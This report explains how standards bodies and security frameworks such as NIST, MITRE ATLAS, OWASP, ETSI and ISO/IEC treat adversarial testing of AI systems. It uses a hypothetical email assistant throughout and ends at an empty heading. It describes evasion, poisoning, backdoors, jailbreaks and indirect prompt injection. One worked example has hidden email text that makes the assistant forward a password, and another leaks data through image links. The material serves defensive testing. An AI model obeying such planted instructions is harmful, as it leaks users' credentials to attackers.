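# How technical standards and industry frameworks treat adversarial testing of AI models

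## What the documents are and what an adversarial test has to state

Adversarial testing means trying to make an AI system fail, as an attacker would, to find out how easily it fails. When a team takes the attacker's role, practitioners usually call the exercise red teaming, though publications differ on whether testing with automated tools alone counts. Standards bodies, government agencies and volunteer security communities publish catalogues of known attacks, testing procedures and lists of security requirements to guide this work. These documents differ a good deal in how much they prescribe and in whether anyone has to follow them.

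A hypothetical company sells an email assistant. A large language model reads the user's incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and can call tools, such as one that sends messages. An input filter, a smaller program in front of the model, scans each email and blocks those that look like attacks. A bank that is a prospective customer asks the company to show that the assistant withstands attack. The bank has some reason to ask, since *LLMail-Inject* (2025) records that Microsoft has already had to issue an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, for an attack of this sort that arrived by email.

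### Attacks on the assistant

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes inputs that stay close to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The best-known cases involve image recognition, such as doctored stop signs that a vision system classifies as speed limit signs. In the email assistant, the natural target is the filter. The attacker rewords a malicious message until the filter labels it harmless.

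Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples the model learns from. Suppose the company retrains its filter on messages that users have marked as safe. An attacker with a few accounts can mark malicious messages as safe and teach the filter to let them through. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008, long before language-model assistants.

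A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should make it refuse. The attacker is typically the user, such as a bank employee who coaxes the assistant into writing a convincing phishing message.

In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in the model's input that override its intended task. The attacker can type them in directly or hide them in a document that the model will read. For an email assistant, hidden instructions matter most, because anyone who knows the address can send a message. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) describes how the application itself retrieves the email and adds its text to the model's input, so the attacker needs no other access.

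In practice attackers combine these attacks. *LLMail-Inject* was a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. To win, an email had to be retrieved by the assistant, get past the defences, and make the model call a tool correctly on the attacker's behalf. Getting past the defences is evasion, and hijacking the tool is prompt injection. A company that tests only its filter therefore gives the bank incomplete evidence, since a weak filter does little harm if the model ignores planted instructions, and a model that follows them is fairly safe behind a very good filter.

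Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked goals that the attacker reaches at least once. The two can differ widely. In the contest data, of 500 attack prompts newly generated from a taxonomy of the successful entries, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. If all 500 had pursued the same goal, the success rate by goals would have been 100% for both models. A 2% rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are rarely independent.

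The attack success rate also depends on the quality of the attacks. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports that existing template attacks succeeded against email agents only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time, and concludes that the templates are inadequate for email agents. A vendor could have presented the same numbers as evidence that the agents are safe.

### What a complete test description states

So before the bank can read anything into a success rate, it needs to know what the company did. A complete description covers nine matters:

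- The system under test: which version of the model, which filter, which tools the assistant can call, and whether the testers attacked the whole product or one part of it.
- The attacker's goal, such as making the assistant forward a confidential message to an outside address.
- The attacker's knowledge and access. Does the attacker know that there is a filter, and how it works? Can they only send email, or also query the filter directly?
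- Whether the attacks adapt to the defence. Testers may design attacks against this filter and revise the ones that fail, or they may run a fixed test set, written in advance and identical for every product.
- The attacker's budget, meaning the limit on queries, time, computing power, skill or change to the input.
- Who or what attacks: security specialists, members of the public, a script, another language model.
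- How the testers judge success.
- When testing stops, which could be after a set number of attempts, at the first success, or when the money runs out.
- What counts as a pass.

The entries about what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what resources they have, make up what security engineers call a threat model. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* describes one for a product almost identical to this one. The attacker wants to get adversarial instructions into email that the assistant processes. They know published injection techniques and whatever is public or guessable about the application. They can write and send emails, manipulate the structure and metadata as well as the text, and refine their attacks by watching how the system responds. This threat model excludes many other attacks, such as tampering with training data. A tester would still have to decide how many rounds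 of refinement to allow, because the description fits ten rounds as well as ten thousand.

Standard terms describe how much an attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Testers assume this to examine the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and at most sends queries and reads the answers. Gray-box covers the range in between. An attacker who has downloaded the company's open-source filter but knows nothing about the model behind it would be a gray-box attacker. If the company tests only black-box attacks and the filter later leaks, the old result no longer describes the risk.

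Descriptions also go out of date when the product changes. *LLMail-Inject* disclosed its defences to participants, strengthened them after observing how they failed in the first phase, and ran the evaluation again. A success rate from the first phase therefore does not describe the assistant tested in the second. The success criterion in *LLMail-Inject* is a good model because a program can check whether the assistant made the right tool call. Jailbreaks are harder to score. Two judges, human or automated, can disagree about whether a phishing message, for example, is convincing enough to count as harmful, and so reach different success rates from the same transcripts.

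The pass mark is the entry that technical experts are least able to supply. Vassilev and colleagues expressly make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. A bank and a hobby club can reasonably make different decisions based on the same 2% figure, but only if someone has written down what it measures.

### Kinds of document and who writes them

Official standards bodies write some of the documents the company might use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly on information technology. Their texts on testing are in two numbered series, 29119 for software and 42119 for AI. Their main product is the international standard, a consensus text that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. ISO issues a technical specification when the subject is still developing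 or when immediate agreement on a full standard is out of reach. It issues a technical report only to inform, for example with survey data or an account of the state of the art. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, uses the same labels a little differently. *Understanding standards* explains that a technical specification contains technical requirements that users need quickly, and that the committee that drafted it can approve it alone. A European Standard also needs the approval of the national standards organisations. ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification in April 2025 and, after a three-month approval procedure, as the European Standard EN 304 223 that December. National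 bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI also has a companion guide with implementation examples, TR 104 128, and a specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216.

Other publishers work outside this system. NIST, a US government agency, has a taxonomy that sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goal and knowledge. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models, an online guide called the AI Exchange, and an AI Testing Guide.

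| Document | Publisher | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 29119 and 42119 series | ISO and IEC | International standards, technical specifications, technical reports |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | European Standard |
| TS 104 216 | ETSI | Technical specification |
| TR 104 128 | ETSI | Technical report |
| AI 100-2 | NIST | Taxonomy |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Knowledge base |
| Top 10 for LLM applications | OWASP | Community list |
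| AI Exchange, AI Testing Guide | OWASP | Community guides |

None of these documents is binding by itself. The World Trade Organization's definition of a standard, which ETSI quotes, specifies that compliance is not mandatory, and *Writing Good Standards*, a drafting brochure, cites EU Regulation 1025/2012 for the same point. The obligation comes from a law or contract that refers to the document. The bank could, for example, write EN 304 223 into its purchase agreement.

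The European Commission can also request a standard to support an EU law, and a company that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" has a recognised way to prove that its product complies with that law. Only three organisations can produce one. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) notes that the regulation designates CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the European standardisation organisations. An OWASP list cannot become a harmonised standard unless one of the three takes up its content.

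Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that judges and contractual partners may decide that a firm should have known and observed even the non-binding content of a standard. They were writing about standards in general for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation.

### Binding force and level of detail

In a standard, the verb shows how binding a sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria from which a user cannot deviate and still claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one course is particularly suitable but others remain open. "May" gives permission. ISO/IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws, and ETSI forbids it except in direct citation.

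Two neighbouring provisions of EN 304 223 show how a requirement differs from a recommendation for the email assistant. The organisation that deploys the system shall conduct testing before deployment, with support from the developer. For security testing, both should use independent testers with relevant technical skills. The deploying organisation cannot claim conformance if nobody tests the assistant, but it can if its own engineers do the testing, because independent testers are only recommended.

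A document's binding force is separate from its level of detail. It can name a matter, describe it, or specify it so closely that two testers working independently would run the same test. The testing requirement in EN 304 223 is fully binding but only names its subject. Suppose one company sends its assistant twenty well-known injection emails in an afternoon, while a competitor pays specialists to attack the filter for a month. Both have conducted testing before deployment, so the provision gives the bank no way to tell them apart.

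The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For attacks on predictive models alone, it lists six capabilities, from control over training data to query access. A tester could use it to fill in much of a threat model. However, the publication is voluntary and includes an explicit notice that it has no force of law.

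This gap matters more for AI than for many other products. ETSI also requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a system is secure, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences are adopted because they appear to work. Evidence that the assistant withstands attack therefore has to come largely from tests, so if a requirement doesn't specify the test, most of its meaning is undefined.

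There are good reasons for writing requirements with little detail. ISO/IEC's rules tell drafters to specify performance rather than design wherever possible, for example by requiring a table to bear a certain load rather than to have four wooden legs. This leaves room for new solutions, although the rules acknowledge that the test procedures can be long, complicated and costly. The same rules exclude phrases like "sufficiently strong" because nobody can verify them, and they direct drafters to put a test method that suits several products in a separate document. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a final draft of guidance for standards writers, likewise distinguishes requirements for a product, methods for checking them, and rules for the organisations that check them. It would therefore be unfair to judge one standard in isolation when a companion document may contain the missing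 procedure.

A companion document becomes part of a standard's requirements when the standard cites it as a normative reference. EN 304 223 has no normative references. ETSI lists the conformance specification TS 104 216, the OWASP AI Exchange, the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS and the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy as informative references, which may help the reader but are not required for conformance.

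## Catalogues of attacks: NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, both of which ETSI cites as informative references, are attack catalogues, meaning ordered lists of attack types with a description of each. OWASP's two top-ten lists are much shorter catalogues. A tester at the email company would probably open one of these first to find out what to try. Its usefulness beyond that depends on what its editors chose to record about each attack.

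### NIST's taxonomy

The March 2025 edition, numbered AI 100-2e2025, draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by Vassilev and colleagues. It is meant to inform other standards and practice guides, and to give people who work on attacks against machine learning a common language. Security engineers, for example, normally speak of confidentiality, while researchers who attack models say "privacy", both when they recover personal data from a model and when they copy the model itself. A bank's security team and a vendor's machine-learning team could easily misunderstand each other as a result.

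NIST classifies attacks by five criteria, the first of which is whether the system is predictive or generative. A predictive model assigns a label or number to its input, and a generative model produces new text, images or other content.

Attacks also differ by the stage at which the attacker acts. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment, the attacker usually works through the model's inputs, either to change its output or to extract information about the model and its training data.

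The third axis is the attacker's goal. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information. For generative systems NIST adds misuse, in which someone gets round a developer's safeguards against harmful uses. The index of attacks also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a model before the customer receives it, although these are more a means than a goal.

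The fourth axis covers the attacker's capabilities. For predictive models, NIST distinguishes control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment and the source code, as well as query access, the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

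A diagram links each class of attack to the capabilities it requires, which helps testers rule attacks out. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training examples and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. If outsiders can't influence the email filter's training data, the tester can rule out backdoor attacks and record why.

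The last axis is the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from white-box to black-box. NIST's definition of white-box includes adaptive attacks, where testers explicitly track what the attacker knows about the defences.

No axis records effort. An attacker with query access who sends ten messages falls into the same class as one who sends ten million.

Each attack in the NIST catalogue has an identifier. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive inside a document or message, is NISTAML.015 and appears three times in the index, under availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021 and say that they don't try to cover them all. They also leave conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, so the catalogue excludes the theft of an administrator password, even though that would completely compromise the email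 assistant.

NIST plans to keep updating the taxonomy, but its publication page for Vassilev and colleagues lists only corrections so far. It uploaded a corrected file on 1 April 2025, and on 3 June it recorded an error on page x that it plans to fix in a future revision. Page x contains the first part of the attack index, so anyone copying numbers from it should check the pending changes first.

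The edition's age matters most for AI agents, which are models that can take actions by calling tools. NIST covered agent security in less than a page, and MITRE and OWASP have both added a good deal on the subject since.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE organises ATLAS by the stages of an attack. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes tactics as the "why" and techniques as the "how". A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting data out of the system, and a technique is a method of achieving it. Sub-techniques are variations on a technique, and mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Each case study lists the steps of a single attack and the technique used at each step.

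ATLAS takes its scheme from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base about intruders in ordinary computer networks. An update log from MITRE ATLAS (2021) lists 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. This makes ATLAS easy to read for security staff who already use ATT&CK. It also means that ATLAS presents an attack on an AI system as a series of steps, of which manipulating the model may be only one.

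The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly from 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025.

Version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity label that grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" ones have worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system, and "realized" ones have been used by attackers in a real incident. A tester with two weeks might sensibly start with the realized techniques. However, the label is based on past use and doesn't show how well a technique works against a particular assistant or how much effort it takes. An easy, effective method can stay at "feasible" until somebody documents a real case.

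In the autumn of 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, to add its first large group of agent techniques, 14 by Vectra AI's count. More came from Secure AI, a project MITRE started in 2024. Its latest phase had 16 corporate contributors, five of them banks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. Some of these may already be in the September 2025 totals, so adding the two sets of figures could count them twice.

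Other websites give later totals, but they are hard to reconcile. Vectra AI reports 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025. *MITRE Corporation*, an unsigned web page, gives the same total for early 2026 but also reports more than 18 new techniques in January. Since MITRE now publishes updates every month, a tester who claims to have covered ATLAS needs to say which version.

Some new ATLAS entries come from investigating incidents. In February 2026, MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Its team mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS tactics and techniques, drew the sequence of steps, and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. According to the unsigned *MITRE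 Corporation* page, this added seven techniques and a case study (AML.CS0050), but MITRE's announcement doesn't give these figures.

Chokepoints are useful to a tester because an effective defence at one could stop several attacks. But the finding comes from one product, and an email assistant with a single tool may have different chokepoints from an agent that can do almost anything on its owner's computer.

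MITRE has also begun to turn catalogue entries into tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the user choose the model. In May 2026 the public release was still being planned. These playbooks would bring ATLAS much closer to a test that two testers could repeat with the same result. However, they would be a fixed test set unless testers rewrote the attacks for each defence.

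### OWASP's top-ten lists

OWASP publishes short lists to help developers and security staff decide what to deal with first. The Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026.

Until then, the ranking depended entirely on practitioners' votes. The new method gives the vote a weight of 75% and incident data 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Invicti, which sells application-security tools, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes the new method as a test of the community's expertise against real incidents.

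The editors also place the ten risks in three concentric rings, as DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language article, reports. The outer ring holds the entry points for an attack. The middle ring holds weaknesses that amplify it, and the centre holds the eventual harm. With the ranks from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Invicti, the list looks like this:

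| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry point |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry point |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Impact |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Amplifier |
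| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier |

Excessive agency means the application gives the model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Both the vote and the incident data supported ranking it higher. The two differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident data.

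Prompt injection also owes its first place to practitioners' votes. On incident data alone, it wouldn't have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but incident counts can't confirm it, because they would look the same if companies kept successful injections to themselves or never noticed them, or if attackers mostly used other methods. Vulnerability databases are also better suited to flaws that a vendor can fix in one product than to a weakness that most applications built on language models share. The top ranking therefore reflects practitioners' judgement about priorities rather than a measured success rate. They may well be right, since they see attacks that never become public.

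Each OWASP entry explains the risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP considers the most effective approach to prompt injection to be assuming that an attacker will eventually get instructions past the model, and limiting what the model may do and where its output can go. For excessive agency, OWASP advises giving the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions.

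OWASP's 2025 defences against prompt injection range from input filtering to adversarial testing, according to SC Media. The prompt injection entry recommends regular penetration tests and attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. This advice is sensible, but a company could follow it with a single afternoon of testing each year. OWASP keeps its detailed test procedures in separate guides.

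In December 2025 OWASP published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, compiled with more than a hundred researchers and practitioners. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. According to OWASP's 2026 LLM list, that list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects. Few products fit neatly into one category. For example, an email assistant that only summarises is a component, but it becomes at least partly an actor when given a tool for sending messages. Invicti advises anyone near the boundary to use both lists.

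### One malicious email in three catalogues

Suppose an outsider sends a user of the email assistant an email that looks like an invoice. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest message containing a password and forward it to an outside address. The filter lets the email through. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and sends the password.

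NIST's taxonomy classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) against a deployed generative system. The attacker aims to compromise privacy and controls something the model reads while it runs. They may have anything from black-box to white-box knowledge.

Because the entry is listed under three goals, the tester has two more cases to try. An email could make the assistant draft a reply with false payment details, which violates integrity, or make it stop summarising, which violates availability.

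The attack also has to get past the filter. Because the filter sorts emails into harmful and harmless, it's a predictive system, and getting past it is evasion (NISTAML.022) or, if the attacker knows almost nothing about the filter, black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). A tester who looks only at the generative AI part of the taxonomy would miss this.

ATLAS puts more emphasis on the order of events. The attacker finds the user's address and prepares the email. When the email reaches the model, the technique is LLM Prompt Injection, in its indirect variant. The assistant then uses its sending tool to send out the password, a technique MITRE calls Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The tester can see several places to stop the attack and check separately whether the filter catches the email, whether the model ignores the hidden text if the email gets through, and whether anything stops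 the message from going out if the model obeys. ATLAS also provides mitigations for the techniques and includes case studies of how attackers have combined them.

OWASP's list splits the attack across three entries. Prompt injection covers the email, which is the entry point. Excessive agency covers the assistant's ability to send messages without asking the user, which amplifies the attack. Sensitive information disclosure covers the harm.

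Two lower-ranked entries suggest further tests. Hidden context exposure covers instructions and tool descriptions that the user never sees. Invicti notes that an attacker who obtains them can aim an injection more precisely, so the tester might first try to get the assistant to reveal how its sending tool works. Improper output handling now includes programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's output. If the assistant's summary contains an image link and the mail program fetches the image, the request could carry the password out in the web address. A test that monitors only the sending tool would wrongly record this attack as unsuccessful. The agentic list adds hijacking of the assistant's goal and misuse of its tool as separate risks.

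After reading the catalogues, the tester can name the attack, describe its stages and list several variants, but most of the other entries in a complete test description are still blank. The tester has to decide whether the attacker can try emails against a copy of the filter, and whether to rewrite blocked emails, how many times and at what cost. They also have to decide who or what will write the emails, and whether success means that the assistant calls the sending tool or that the password arrives.

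Two testers could work from identical catalogue entries and settle these matters so differently that their results have almost nothing in common.

### Coverage as evidence

Catalogues are still useful because a shared vocabulary saves work when organisations share findings. OWASP's 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and NIST's guidance on generative AI. If the email company reports its finding in OWASP's terms, the bank can look it up in ATLAS. Invicti notes that OWASP cites a fixed version of each framework, so the references stay correct when the frameworks change.

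OWASP's and NIST's categories don't match exactly. OWASP's definition of prompt injection can cover accidents, because it includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks, and lists indirect injection under a separate number.

Catalogues also help testers cover attacks they might otherwise miss. A jailbreak specialist, for example, may never think of poisoned training data. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use the list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. If the row for supply-chain attacks is blank, someone has to explain why. This is probably the strongest reason to use a catalogue in testing, because tests produce no evidence about attacks that nobody tries.

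Incident reporting also depends on categories. OWASP had to sort 6,639 incidents into types before it could compare them with votes, and MITRE needed named techniques before it could find the ones that recurred around OpenClaw. Over time, testers may learn from such records which attacks people actually use. If OWASP is right about prompt injection, the records currently under-represent some attacks badly.

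A company can misuse a completed checklist by presenting it as proof that its product withstands attack. A ticked row shows that somebody tried at least one attack of that type, but not how good the attack was or how often they tried. At the success rates that *Your Mailbox Is Mine* reports for template attacks on email agents, a tester who ran ten of them would have a 43% to 63% chance of seeing all ten fail, assuming independent attempts. If all ten failed, the company could tick "prompt injection" and truthfully report that every attack had failed.

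More attempts per technique would help, but a tester with a fixed budget would then have to cover fewer techniques. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, a tester needs about 300 independent attacks in a row to fail. Spread over the 66 techniques in ATLAS 5.0.0, 300 attempts come to four or five each. Making 300 attempts at every technique would take almost 20,000 in total, and the results still wouldn't show how often better attacks than those tested would succeed.

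A single row can also cover very different methods. The 2026 edition extended prompt injection to instructions hidden in images and audio, which Invicti considers mostly undefended. A tester who tried only text could have ticked the prompt injection row in both 2025 and 2026, but would have missed more of the risk in 2026.

Security teams have met this problem in conventional networks, where they often count how many ATT&CK techniques their detection rules cover. The research centre where Sundar works has published case studies on it. One examined 144 detection rules for Windows logs and concluded that mapping rules to ATT&CK doesn't by itself reveal their depth or quality. Another, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high technique coverage can hide rules that miss some implementations of a technique or that lack robustness or precision. These studies concern detecting intruders,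 so they aren't direct evidence about tests of AI models. The same reasoning applies, though, because a technique can be carried out in many ways and stopping one of them counts as coverage.

The publishers of these catalogues never offered them as measurements. NIST describes its taxonomy as a starting point for a common language, and OWASP's lists set priorities. OWASP's editors also question whether developers should aim for resistance to injection: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker fools the model.

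This advice suggests a test that depends much less on the quality of the attacks. The tester assumes that the injection has already worked, makes the assistant's model issue whatever commands an attacker would want, and checks which ones get through. If the assistant can send messages only to addresses the user has confirmed, an attacker can't use the sending tool to get the password out of the company, however many attempts the injection took. But an assistant has to do some things on its own to be useful, and for those the bank still needs to know how hard it is to fool the model.

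## Test procedures: the ISO/IEC standards and OWASP's testing guides

A tester who has chosen attacks from a catalogue still has to decide which to run first, set up a safe environment to run them in, and report the results to someone who can act on them. Software testers developed procedures for this long before language models existed, and ISO/IEC are basing their AI testing standards on them. OWASP's guides instead start from what an attacker would do.

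### The 29119 test process

ISO and IEC publish the 29119 series on software testing with IEEE, an international association of engineers. Part 1 introduces the concepts, Part 2 describes the processes, Part 3 covers documentation and Part 4 covers test design techniques. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the series to AI. It states that any organisation can use the series for any form of software testing, manual or automated, scripted or unscripted.

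The processes operate at three levels. At the organisational level, a company sets testing policies for all its projects. At the management level, a test manager plans, monitors and closes a particular project. At the dynamic level, testers design tests, run the software and report what goes wrong. Dynamic testing means running the software, whereas in static testing people or tools examine something without executing it, as when a reviewer reads a training set.

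The steps are easiest to follow in an example without AI. Suppose the company's email program must reject attachments larger than 25 megabytes.

The test manager begins by finding out what the product is for and who depends on it, then lists what could go wrong and decides which tests will address each risk. The test plan also covers staff, schedule and the conditions for stopping. The people affected should agree to the plan before testing starts, because the conditions for stopping are much harder to argue about once everyone has seen the results.

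In the design step, a tester turns the rule about attachments into test cases, each with a starting condition, an input and an expected result. One common technique, equivalence partitioning, divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, here files below and above the limit, and takes at least one from each. Boundary value analysis adds a file of exactly 25 megabytes and another one byte larger, since programmers often make mistakes at limits. The tester can then report coverage, the share of the groups or boundaries that the test cases exercise.

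Next, someone prepares the test environment, separate from real customers, with a server, accounts and files. They also record the version of everything installed, because the results apply only to that configuration.

Testers run each test case, compare the actual result with the expected one and log both. If the two differ, they file an incident report with enough detail for a developer to reproduce the problem. The cause may be a fault in the program, a wrong test case or a badly configured server. After a repair, testers repeat the failed test and usually some others, in case the repair broke something else.

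To close the project, the test manager checks what the team completed against the plan, archives the test cases for reuse, and writes a report listing unresolved faults. In practice the steps overlap, and the team can have to return to design or even planning after an incident.

### Deciding whether an output is correct

All of this relies on knowing the expected result. Testers call the source of that result a test oracle. For the attachment limit, the oracle is the product's specification. But nobody can write down the correct summary of thirty emails in advance. Many summaries would be acceptable, and the same model may produce a different one each time. Testers call this the oracle problem.

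Several methods partly solve this problem. A tester can check a property of the output instead of its full text, such as whether the summary has fewer than 200 words. Human or automated judges can rate the output, though they may disagree. Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for two related inputs. If the tester adds a line of white text on a white background to an ordinary email, the assistant should call the same tools as before. If the hidden line makes the assistant send a message, the tester can see the failure without knowing what a perfect summary looks like.

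Adversarial tests partly avoid the oracle problem because the attacker's goal provides a criterion for success. If the goal is to obtain a password, the attack succeeds when the attacker obtains it. Scoring is harder when the attacker wants something that the assistant sometimes does anyway. For example, an injected instruction might tell the assistant to leave a fraud warning out of the daily summary, but language models also omit information without being told to, so a missing warning is not proof that the attack worked.

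According to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), one difference between traditional red teaming and red teaming of generative AI is how testers determine whether an attack succeeded. A conventional exercise has a clear result, such as whether the team stole the administrator's credentials. With a generative model, testers have to distinguish successful attacks from normal variation in the model's output, which OWASP says requires statistically rigorous methods.

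A test can require many summaries. Suppose the assistant omits an important message from 1% of its summaries without the injected instruction and from 3% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 770 summaries with the instruction and as many without it. A team that generates only twenty of each will most likely see nothing unusual.

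### Risk-based testing in TS 42119-2

ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, a 34-page technical specification, in November 2025. Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), proposed it and edited it with the software-testing specialist Stuart Reid. ISO/IEC's committees for AI and for software engineering formed a joint working group, which took five years to write the specification.

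The specification's two central requirements are that organisations test AI systems and their components according to 29119-2 and document the tests according to 29119-3. Both parts are normative references, so they are binding for conformance. Much of the rest of the specification explains how to choose tests based on risk.

ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of a negative event and its severity. The team identifies possible risks, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and combines the two into a level of exposure. It then ranks the risks and decides how to treat them. Testing is one treatment, but a company may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan. ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can increase another. For example, if the email company makes its filter stricter, the filter may block genuine invoices.

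For each risk that testing can address, the team chooses one or more test approaches. It might review the training data, adopt a practice such as continuous testing, or pick a type of test that focuses on one quality, such as security. It can also choose the test level. Conventional software has four common levels: units of code, the integration of components, the whole system, and acceptance by the customer. TS 42119-2 adds data quality testing and model testing between the unit and integration levels.

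When a system contains several models, the team applies both additional levels to each of them. The email assistant contains two, the filter and the language model. If the company trained the filter itself but bought the language model, it can examine the filter's training data but probably not the language model's. Model testing can show how often the filter misses a malicious email. The company has to test the components together to find out whether an email that gets through leads to a stolen password.

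This way of choosing tests suits ordinary faults better than attacks. The factors ISO/IEC mentions for estimating likelihood include the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and historical information. These predict reasonably well how many bugs a program has. But an attacker may search for the one input in a million that causes a failure and then send it repeatedly, so its rarity in normal use is almost no protection.

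Historical information can mislead. OWASP found that prompt injection would not have made its top ten based on incident data alone, and a company that estimated likelihood from the same records might not test for it. The company can avoid this by asking how much an attacker would gain and how easily they could try. The risk-based method allows these questions, but someone on the team has to think of them.

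ISO/IEC's free sample covers the definitions, the general method and the test levels. It mentions red teaming only to point readers to the planned Part 7, and gives security testing as an example of a test type. The table of contents lists "specialist AI model test types" on pages 18 to 20, but only buyers can read those pages. The binding requirements in the free pages concern how a company organises and records its tests, so a company could meet them with a very weak set of attacks.

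Such records would still help the bank. Its security team could see from a proper test plan and incident log that the company had tried only twenty well-known emails, which the team couldn't learn from just a statement that the assistant "passed testing".

### The planned red-teaming part

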